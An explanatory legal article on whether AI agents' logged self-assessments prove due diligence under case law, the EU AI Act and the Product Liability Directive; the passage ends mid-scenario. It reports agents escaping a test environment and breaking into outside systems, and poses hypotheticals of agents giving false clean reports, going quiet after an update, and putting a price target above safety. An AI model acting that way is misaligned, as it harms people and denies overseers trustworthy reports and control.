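# Model-generated self-assessments as evidence of due diligence

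## What is a model's self-assessment, and what does due diligence require?

A model's self-assessment is a statement an AI model makes about its own output, conduct, confidence or compliance with its instructions. These statements have become more common because companies now give whole tasks to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps using software tools such as a database search or an email account. An agent often ends a task with a line about how it went, and the company's software stores that line with the rest of the task's record.

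Due diligence is the care that a person or company must show it took to prevent a harm or a breach of law. Companies have long proved it with records such as inspection sheets, test certificates and training registers. A stored self-assessment looks like an inspection sheet, but whether a regulator, court or incident investigator should treat it as one depends on how it was produced and what a record of a check has to prove.

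### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide applications for personal loans. The agent reads an application, fetches the applicant's credit file, compares their income with their debts and refuses the loan. It then adds to the log: "Checked for prohibited factors: none used. Confidence 0.96." Prohibited factors are characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, that discrimination law bars the bank from holding against an applicant. Three weeks later the applicant complains, and an employee opens the case file, which may contain five kinds of record.

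| Record | Who or what writes it | When | In the loan file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | The software around the model | As each step happens | Times, the request for the credit file, the refusal as sent |
| Reasoning trace | The model | While it works towards the decision | Notes on income, debts and address |
| Verdict on the finished work | The model | After the decision | "Checked for prohibited factors: none used" |
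| Stated confidence | The model | Along with the verdict | "0.96" |
| Later explanation | The model, at someone's request | After the complaint | A paragraph of reasons for the refusal |

Only the event log comes from something other than the model, and the logging duties in the EU AI Act mainly concern this kind of record. Because the log also stores whatever the model wrote, it is easy to confuse with the model's own statements. The log is good evidence that the agent wrote "none used" at a certain minute, but no evidence that the statement is true.

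The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, comes before the decision and may show part of how the decision came about, but it is not guaranteed to include every influence on the refusal. The verdict comes after the decision. A verdict that reports no fault is called a clean report, and one that reports a fault or a breach is called an adverse report. The model wrote the 0.96 beside the verdict as text, like the rest. Nobody at the bank calculated it, and it is unclear whether it refers to the check or the refusal. Researchers have to measure how often models that write such numbers are right.

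The later explanation is the furthest removed from the decision. The model usually has no memory of a decision it made three weeks ago, so the employee has to supply the file, and the model writes its explanation from the same papers any human reader could use. If the bank has changed models in the meantime, the explanation will come from a model that took no part in the decision.

### Reasonable care and who has to prove it

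Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. In an ordinary civil claim, the injured party has to prove it. The term "due diligence" is more common in the law of regulatory offences. Legislatures make it an offence to sell unsafe food or to pollute a river, whether or not anyone meant to, but they often allow a defence of due diligence. British statutes word this defence in much the same way each time. Under section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, the accused must prove that they took "all reasonable precautions" against the offence and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid it. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Lord Diplock, one of the House of Lords judges, called due diligence "the converse of negligence". The standard of care is thus roughly the same in both settings, but under the defence the accused has to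 prove that they met it.

The Supreme Court of Canada gave the fullest argument for putting it there in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a contractor, Cherokee Disposal and Construction, to dispose of all its refuse. Cherokee covered several freshwater springs with fill and piled garbage on top, creating a mound that sloped steeply to within twenty feet of a creek. Pollution followed, a court convicted Cherokee, and prosecutors also charged the city.

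Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, divided offences into three kinds according to the role of fault. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. For offences of absolute liability, it need only prove the act, however careful the defendant was. For offences of strict liability, which fall between these, the prosecution must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant can avoid conviction by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. Dickson rejected absolute liability as the normal rule partly because he saw no evidence that it makes anyone more careful, since a firm that already takes every reasonable precaution has none left to take. He put the burden of proving reasonable care on the defendant because the defendant is usually the only one who knows what it did to avoid the breach, especially if it is "a large and complex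 corporation".

That reasoning applies well to the bank, because a refused applicant cannot see the agent's instructions, tests or logs. But under such a rule, a company with nothing in its files loses, so companies have a strong reason to put something in them.

According to Dickson, the defendant must show that it had "a proper system to prevent commission of the offence" and took reasonable steps to make the system work. The city could not rely on its contract with Cherokee. A municipality, he wrote, "cannot slough off responsibility by contracting out the work", because it can control the people it hires. A householder who pays for rubbish collection has no such control. A bank that buys its lending agent from a software firm and decides what the agent may do looks more like the city than the householder. The city had offered no evidence of diligence and the trial judge had not considered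 the defence, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

Food and pollution cases are useful here because judges in those cases have spent decades deciding how much weight to give a company's record of its own checks. A complaint of discrimination in lending would follow its own rules, though, and the bank could not simply borrow a defence from food or pollution law.

### "All special offers O.K."

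The closest thing in those decisions to the agent's log line is an entry made by the manager of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, England. On the morning of 26 September 1969, he wrote "All special offers O.K." in a book that the company required him to keep, but he had not checked the soap powder. The evening before, an assistant had found the cut-price packets of Radiant sold out and, without telling him, had filled the shelf with packets at the full price of 3s 11d. The poster in the window still advertised Radiant at 2s 11d. A pensioner paid the full price and went to the local inspector of weights and measures. After the inspector complained, the manager added the same entry for earlier days of that week.

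Tesco's defence succeeded despite the false record. The magistrates had found that the company chose its managers carefully and had sent this one on a six-day course and then a half-day course on the Act in question. A branch inspector responsible for only six to eight stores visited every week. An area controller responsible for some 24 stores ranked above the inspector, and a regional director ranked above the controller. The inspector and the controller also read the book, which counted as part of this supervision. The defence depended on people going to the shop to check, so it did not require the record to be true.

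If the book had been all Tesco could produce, the result would surely have been different. Lord Reid said that magistrates who accepted "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" would not be doing their duty. Lord Diplock required the company to devise an effective system and to satisfy itself that its staff were following it.

One part of Tesco's victory does not carry over to AI. The House of Lords treated the store manager as "another person", separate from the company, whom the authorities could prosecute. A model has no legal personality, so the bank cannot name its agent as someone to prosecute.

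### Records and assurances that failed

A case from Croydon, in south London, shows how incomplete a record can be when it is poorly supervised. In November 2008, two fifteen-year-olds working with trading standards officers (the local officials who enforce consumer law) bought a utility knife from a shop there without being challenged. For about 18 months, the shop had kept a "Refusals Book" in which staff were supposed to note each restricted sale they refused. A director testified that he looked at it every evening. One assistant estimated that she refused a sale about once a day, but the book had only one entry from her, so by her estimate about twenty were missing. None of the entries described the customer, although staff thought the book was there to help them recognise people who came back.

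The Crown Court criticised a shop's book, signs and staff training but was still "just persuaded" that the shop had been diligent. In *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), two High Court judges held that no reasonable court could have reached that conclusion from those findings, and directed a conviction. The Crown Court had apparently asked whether the shop was guilty of some positive fault, when it should have asked whether the shop had proved its precautions. Mr Justice Roderick Evans wrote that an employer must use all due diligence to ensure that its measures are "maintained, adhered to by his employees and continue to be adequate" for the risk and the business.

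The law didn't require the shop to keep a Refusals Book, and the gaps in the book revealed the shop's failings. An agent's log would probably have no gaps. The bank's agent can write "none used" after every one of a hundred thousand decisions with almost no effort, whether or not any real check took place. A complete set of self-assessments is therefore very weak evidence of care, whereas a complete paper book at least suggested that somebody had taken trouble over it.

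Courts have been just as unwilling to accept a supplier's word. Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases*, a summary written for traders, includes several attempts:

- In *Taylor v Lawrence Fraser* (1977) a wholesaler sold toys with too much lead in the paint. It held the manufacturers' written undertaking that the toys complied with the regulations. The defence failed because the wholesaler could have had the paint analysed.
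- In *Riley v Webb* (1987) the order forms carried a general condition that all goods must meet the law, and the wholesaler had dealt with the supplier for 15 years. The court wanted at least a specific statement about the goods, or a contract term naming the regulations.
- In *Garrett v Boots* (1980) the retailer had told its suppliers about the regulations on pencils and had made compliance a term of the contract. It had done no random sampling of its own.
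- In *Sherratt v Geralds* (1970) a jeweller trusted a wholesaler's reputation and sold a "waterproof" watch that filled with water. Nobody had put one in a glass of water.

In each of these cases, the assurance came from a party with a stake in the answer, and the seller could have done more. The court in *Boots* went further. It accepted that sampling might not have found the bad pencils, but still held that a retailer of that size should have sampled. Less might have been enough for a small village shop. If a wholesaler cannot rely on a manufacturer's word about paint, it is hard to see why a bank should rely on its agent's word about the agent's own decision, unless the bank has a separate reason to trust it.

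A defendant therefore needs a system that suits the risk and must be able to show that it is working. City of Nottingham Trading Standards' *Ensuring compliance with Trading Standards law* (2011) similarly advises businesses to have a system and a method of making sure people follow it, to make both more thorough where failure could have serious or widespread consequences, and to keep records of the checks. Canadian courts apply a similar test. OHS Insider's *A system for ensuring compliance is required for due diligence* interprets the case law as requiring both a compliance system and steps to make it effective, and reports that an Ontario appeal court in 2016 reversed a finding that a fishery company had been diligent.

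A company's own evidence still counts. Business Companion, a government-backed guidance site for British traders, accepts a manufacturer's in-house test report as a valid way to demonstrate safety, but adds that a report from an accredited laboratory gives far more confidence. Companies that actually follow their systems can also succeed with a due diligence defence, even when the breach is clear. In *Kilhey Court Hotels v Wigan* (2004), a hotel did not dispute that its kitchen was dirty and that some of its food was mouldy. According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme, the hotel's procedures had been gone into "with great care and at considerable length", and the High Court accepted that the hotel had been diligent and quashed the conviction.

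### Sound work, or a check that ran

The bank's log line contains a claim about the work, that no prohibited factor influenced the refusal, and a claim about an event, that a check took place. The Tesco manager's entry also contained both kinds of claim, and on that morning both were false.

The event is much easier to prove, provided there was one. Suppose the bank's software resubmits each application with the applicant's sex changed and compares the two decisions. The event log will then hold the second submission, its time and its result, which prove that a check ran, whatever the agent wrote about it. If the agent only produced the sentence, writing it may have been the only event. The importer in *Rotherham v Raysun* (1988), another of the cases that Oxfordshire County Council summarises, failed on a similar point. It imported crayons from Hong Kong and had asked its agents there to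 pass on only adverse test reports. None arrived, but the court held that this did not show that any tests had occurred. A company that tells its AI agent to make an entry only when something is wrong would be in much the same position.

Proof that a check ran is useful because due diligence concerns what the company did, and a careful company can still produce faulty work. But a check can run every time and have no chance of finding the fault. Suppose the agent marks down applicants from a postcode where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Neither changing the sex on the form nor searching the file for mentions of ethnic origin will reveal this. Both checks will find no problem, and the log will accurately record that they ran.

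The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose one refusal in twenty is tainted (all the figures here are invented). If the check gives a clean report on 99% of sound refusals and also on 99% of tainted ones, the ratio is 1, and the bank learns nothing from a clean report. If the check catches four tainted refusals in five, it gives a clean report on 99% of the sound ones and 20% of the tainted ones. The ratio is then about 5, and the chance that a refusal with a clean report is tainted falls from 5% to about 1%. The two cases differ in the share of tainted refusals the check misses. The log line would be the same in both, so the bank can measure that share only by trying the check on decisions it already knows to be bad.

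Defendants have failed to prove due diligence when their checks were not shown to be adequate or did not address the relevant question. In *P&M Supplies v Devon* (1991), an importer of soft toys with detachable eyes showed that it had inspected 114 toys and tested 18 from a batch of 80,000. The court held that the company had to prove the sample was statistically adequate and had not done so. In *Balding v Lew-Ways* (1995), the maker of a tricycle with a dangerous protrusion had a test report showing compliance with the published standard, but had never asked whether the tricycle met the safety requirements in the regulations. In another case, a dealer who sold a cross-breed as a Sheltie had taken the dog to a vet, who raised no objection, but nobody had asked the vet what breed it was.

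The bank's position most resembles that of the successful defendant in *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972), a crisp manufacturer that had sold underweight bags. The company used the best filling machines available, but no machine could avoid an occasional light bag, and weighing 20 million bags a week individually was economically impossible. The court accepted the defence because the company's efficient system of random checks ensured that no machine was consistently underfilling.

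## Would logged self-assessments satisfy the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties?

A file of self-assessments would not satisfy the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties. The Act requires certain AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies behind them must store those records, use them to monitor the systems and give authorities access on request. Some self-assessments, mainly adverse ones, still belong in the records. A company can harm itself by sending an authority a favorable self-assessment that it has reason to doubt.

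The duties apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some of these are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and toys. Others stand alone, and Annex III lists their uses. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so the bank's lending agent is high-risk.

The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that the European Parliament and the Council signed in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delays are 16 and 12 months. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also includes a transitional rule that exempts a system already on the market when its date arrives until its design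 changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. A lending agent that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the duties.

If the bank buys its agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank would become the provider if it put its own name on the agent, or if it took a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk and used it to decide loans.

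### What the system must record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
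- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

The application as received, the request for the credit file, the model version and the refusal as sent would help with these. The self-assessment "Checked for prohibited factors: none used" helps very little, because it identifies no danger and the agent may write it after every refusal.

An adverse report is different because it can identify a situation that may endanger a fundamental right, as when the agent writes that the applicant's ethnic origin affected the refusal. The statement may be wrong, since models can misdescribe their own decisions, but a provider would struggle to explain why its system had not recorded it.

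The stated confidence belongs in the log if the bank's software acts on it. If the software sends refusals with a confidence below 0.80 to an employee and the rest straight to the applicant, then this refusal skipped human review because its stated confidence was 0.96, whether or not that number was accurate. Article 13 also requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider whose agent writes "Confidence 0.96" should therefore tell the bank what the number refers to.

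A company might argue that self-assessments are enough on their own. The Act does not define "event", the agent's writing of a verdict is something that happened, and software recorded it automatically. All of that is true, but Article 12 also requires the log to make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. From the verdict alone, an investigator could not tell which credit file the agent had read, or whether it had read one at all. The log also has to help people notice when the system goes wrong, and an agent that decides badly may also judge its decisions badly. The surrounding software can record the credit-file request correctly even when the agent's judgement is poor. (Article 12 does not require the log to be signed or tamper-evident.)

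Even a full event log may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that recording inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors is insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading is contested and the article is untested, but the gap is real. If an employee was supposed to review the refusal, the bank needs a record of what that employee saw and did, which the agent's self-assessment cannot provide.

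### The minimum list for biometric identification

Article 12 lists the specific minimum that logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 12 has no such list for the lending agent, but each item on the biometric list has a rough counterpart in the loan file.

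| Required for remote biometric identification | Rough counterpart for the lending agent |
|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | When the agent opened and decided the application |
| The reference database that the system checked | The credit register that the agent consulted |
| The input data that led to a match | The application and credit file behind the refusal |
| The people who verified the result | The employee who reviewed the refusal, if anyone did |

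Although this use has the strictest rules, the list includes neither the system's own judgement of its work nor a score for how good the match was. The people in the last row are included because Article 14 bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

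The provider of a lending agent has to decide for itself which events serve the three purposes. The wording is open enough that its logs could include self-assessments, but the provider has to justify what it leaves out.

### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards, including the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually give providers more detail. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it was at the final draft stage. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system, but does not mention a model's verdicts on its own work. iTeh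 Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition.

A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, will connect this technical work to the Act. Smith explains that an annex in the European standards matches their clauses to the Act's requirements, which creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows such a standard can expect authorities to presume that it meets the matching requirements. Consultation on the draft began in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication as planned for May 2027, about six months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

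According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. It also covers how a provider should use risk management to choose which events to log. A provider would probably log a self-assessment as a possible sign of changing performance, if its risk analysis gave a reason to include it.

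### Who keeps the logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law is the most likely source of an exception. A bank must keep its logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

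A six-month retention period would be enough for the applicant who complained after three weeks, but it is much shorter than the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. Unless financial services law required the bank to keep the record of a refusal longer, someone who first suspects discrimination after a year may find that the record is gone, even though the description of the agent is still available.

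Neither article treats self-assessments separately. On a plain reading, once the system has automatically logged a self-assessment, the company must keep it with the other logs, even if it is unfavorable.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

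The provider would learn far more about compliance by comparing refusal rates between groups, or by having people decide a sample of the applications again, than by counting clean reports.

A sudden change in the count is more useful. If the agent reported a problem in one refusal out of 500 until March and has reported none since a model update in April, the provider should find out whether the agent has improved or has stopped reporting problems. Article 72 also requires, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover a second model that reviews the agent's refusals.

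The bank has its own monitoring duty under Article 26, but it counts as having fulfilled that duty if it follows the governance rules in financial services law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so it does not appear to release the bank from the duty in the same article to warn others and suspend the system when it has reason to think the agent presents a risk.

### Serious incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal could qualify even if nobody is injured.

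Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The latest it may report is 15 days after it learns of the incident or, in some cases, after the deployer does. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

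It is unclear whether an adverse report starts this clock before anyone reads it. The agent could record that ethnic origin affected a refusal, and the entry could go unread until the applicant complains. The clock starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware, and the agent is neither. The bank could therefore argue that it knew nothing until an employee opened the file. But a provider that leaves adverse reports unread is not analysing them actively and systematically, so this argument would expose it to a separate complaint under Article 72.

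After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replacing the model on the day of the complaint could breach this rule. Asking the agent to explain its refusal would not alter the system, but it would hardly count as an investigation.

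### What the authorities can ask for

The supervisor for a bank's lending agent is normally the national authority that already supervises the bank. If it makes a reasoned request, the provider must supply the documents that demonstrate conformity and give access to the logs it controls. Article 74 also gives the supervisor full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The supervisor can demand the source code too, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity, and only after other tests and audits have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

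National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the supervisor. If it does not settle whether discrimination occurred, Article 77 lets them ask the supervisor to organise technical testing of the system. A log full of clean reports might therefore lead to the resubmission test that the bank should have run itself. Under Article 82, an authority can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights.

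### How care affects a fine

The British food and trading statutes give a careful defendant a complete defence. Article 99 of the AI Act, which governs most fines, contains no such defence, but care does affect whether a company pays a fine and how large it is. A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures is the limit. The factors for the authority to consider include:

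- the technical and organisational measures the company had in place
- whether the breach was intentional or negligent
- how the authority found out, and in particular whether the company reported it
- how well the company cooperated, and what it did to reduce the harm.

Self-assessments could count as part of the company's measures. Suppose the bank had the agent flag doubtful refusals, gave employees time to read the flags, and regularly measured how many bad refusals the agent missed. The flags would then support the bank's case as the manager's book supported Tesco's, though they would support it very little if nobody read them.

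### Sending an authority a clean report

Article 99 has a separate penalty for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For a large company, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €100 million, compared with €300 million for a breach of its main duties.

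Suppose the bank tests the agent's check on 200 refusals it knows to be tainted, and the agent reports 198 of them as clean. A month later, the supervisor asks how the bank prevents discrimination. The bank sends 100,000 log entries reading "none used" and leaves out the test results. Every entry is a genuine record of what the agent wrote, but the answer is incomplete. It is also misleading, because it implies that the bank has a working check when the bank knows it does not.

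If the supervisor had asked only for the logs, a complete copy would have been an accurate reply. The bank takes a risk when it adopts the agent's statement as its own, for example by writing in the covering letter that it checks every decision for prohibited factors.

A bank that never tested the check is in a less certain position. It did not lie deliberately, but it passed on a claim without any basis for believing it. Article 99's penalty for misleading information does not mention intent or negligence, whereas Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, requires one or the other. On the wording of Article 99, an honest mistake could therefore lead to a fine, although the bank's state of mind would affect the amount. Reliance on the agent's statement looks more like mitigation than a defence, and the mitigation would be weak if the check had been easy to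 test.

The doubt also creates duties. A provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer with reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using it. The bank with 198 misses in its files should have acted before the supervisor wrote to it, and more clean reports from the same agent would not have removed the reason for doubt.

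### When a company assesses itself

The Act lets many companies certify their own systems, which may seem to weaken the case against letting a model assess itself. For most uses in Annex III, including lending, the provider demonstrates that its system meets the Act's requirements through internal control, a form of conformity assessment that involves no outside body. The provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity.

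The provider's own assessment bears little resemblance to an agent's log line. The provider's people assess the design of the whole system before it goes on sale, using technical documentation and test results. They work under a quality management system that must specify which tests the company performs and how often. The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, which it must keep for ten years. The log entry "None used" concerns one refusal, is written after the event and creates no obligations. A provider could use a set of such verdicts as test data after comparing them with the right answers, but the conclusion would still be the provider's.

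For some systems, legislators wanted more assurance and required an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that must be independent of the provider and whose assessors must not have helped design the system. The Commission can extend this requirement to lending and most other Annex III uses. A provider that substantially modifies its agent needs a new assessment and cannot rely on the old declaration or on the new version's self-assessment.

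### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major enforcement cases under the Act concern its rules for general-purpose AI models, which are separate from the logging duties. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. That summer an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

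Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

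Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. For providers of general-purpose models, the same 3% ceiling on fines applies to supplying misleading information as to breaching the rules themselves. Under Article 91, the company remains fully responsible even when its lawyers supply the answers. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

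Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents that break into other organisations' computers are certainly acting in the real world. The companies can answer that they planned closed tests, and that the Act's rules on real-world testing are written for companies that intend to run such tests and write a plan for them. The exclusion applies only before a model goes on the market, so it would be much harder to invoke for a model already on sale at the time of the test.

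## What would self-assessments prove in a product liability or negligence case?

Self-assessments that found no problems would rarely win either kind of case for a company, but an adverse one that it ignored could help the claimant in both. Product liability is strict, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by showing that it was careful. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A negligence case is about whether the company took enough care, so a record of checks is at least relevant.

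Most product liability and negligence claims begin with an injury. Suppose an agent runs the boilers in people's homes. Each night it compares energy prices, sets the hot water temperature and logs "Checked water temperature: safe." One evening the water from a bath tap comes out at 68°C and scalds a child. The firm that sold the agent finds that it reported the water as safe that night and on nearly every night before.

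### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws implementing it. An injured person sues under those laws. If a state is late in adopting them, the injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

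The definition of a product now expressly includes software, except free and open-source software provided outside any commercial activity. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* cites a recital that names developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a boiler maker builds the agent into its boilers, both the boiler maker and the agent's developer are liable for a defect in the agent, and the boiler maker cannot avoid liability to the family by blaming the developer.

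The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. The scald plainly qualifies as personal injury. A refused loan is none of these, so the bank's applicant would have to bring a claim under discrimination law, data protection law or some other national law.

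### When is the agent defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and ability to keep learning after sale. The article's list does not include the manufacturer's efforts to make the product safe.

A clean report can also count against the firm. If the family's app displays "Checked water temperature: safe" every evening, the message is part of the product's presentation, which is also on the list, and it raises the level of safety the family can expect. The court must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose. If a firm sold a second model as a safety monitor for boilers, it could hardly defend that model with the clean report it produced on the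 night of the scald, because the model was meant to prevent such injuries.

### Getting hold of the log

The child's parents do not have the firm's records at first. Under Article 9, once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must require the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. A medical report and a reading from the tap might be enough. Disclosure can include the event log, the self-assessments and the firm's test results, but only where necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also order the firm to present the material in an easily understandable form, which matters when a log has a million lines. Using the same model to summarize the material would be risky, because the summary would also be a self-assessment.

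The parents still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 helps them with several presumptions.

| What the case shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The firm failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
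| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A firm that hands over its clean reports and withholds the adverse ones therefore risks a presumption against it on the point the clean reports were meant to prove. The second row is connected to the AI Act because the directive's preamble extends that row's presumption to products that lack the means to log their operation as the law requires. If the Act's logging duties cover the boiler agent and its software can store only self-assessments, the parents may not have to prove a defect.

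The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, but the clean report for that night will not help, because it comes from the product whose soundness is in dispute and the thermometer reading contradicts it. The parents could even use the report as proof that the agent's check failed to detect water at 68°C. The event log might help the firm. If it shows that the agent requested 50°C and that the boiler's sensor read 50°C all evening, the fault may lie in the plumbing.

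The firm may no longer have that log. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally lasts ten years from the product's release, or 25 for an injury that is slow to appear. A firm that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could face a presumption of defect with no evidence to rebut it. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive covers only evidence the firm still has, so what happens if it deletes a log before anyone sues will depend largely on national law.

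### Defences that do not depend on care

Article 11 lists the defences, and taking care is not itself one of them. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving, for example, that it never put the product on the market or that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. It can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. That exception leaves the defence of little use to the maker of an AI agent.

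Self-assessments are most likely to come up in the development-risk defence, where the firm must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The firm might argue that its agent checked the water every night for a year and found nothing, but that shows only what one checker found, and a cheap thermometer would have found the fault. An adverse report would make the defence very hard to sustain, because a defect that the agent had already described was evidently discoverable. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

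Sending the warning to the customer can help the firm a little. If the app had warned an adult that the water was dangerously hot and the adult had got into the bath anyway, the court could reduce the compensation. But as Article 13 is worded, a parent who ignored the warning is a third party, whose carelessness does not reduce what the firm owes the child.

### How a negligence claim uses the same records

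Negligence and similar fault-based claims remain matters of national law in Europe. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The bank's applicant therefore has no EU law on AI liability to rely on for disclosure or the presumption.

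In the United States, a negligence claimant must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Courts seldom calculate this with real figures, but the test explains why a clean report is weak evidence of care. If an agent's self-assessment cannot detect scalding water, it does not reduce the probability of harm, so the firm has the same reason to fit a temperature limiter as if the agent had checked nothing.

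Clean reports have some value if the firm had good grounds for trusting them. Suppose it had compared the agent's verdicts with thermometer readings in 500 homes and found that the agent caught almost every dangerous setting. A court could then find that the firm reasonably relied on the verdicts, though most of the proof would come from the thermometer readings.

American claimants can also allege a design defect, for which many states apply strict liability. One widely used test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In California, a claimant can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts are still deciding how far these rules apply to software. Where the rules apply, a claimant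 can use an adverse report to identify a better design. If the agent could write that a setting was dangerous, the firm could probably have programmed the boiler to block it.

### A warning that nobody read

Suppose the agent had written 17 days before the scald: "Bath tap may exceed 60°C. Setting applied to meet price target." The software stored the entry, but nobody at the firm opened it.

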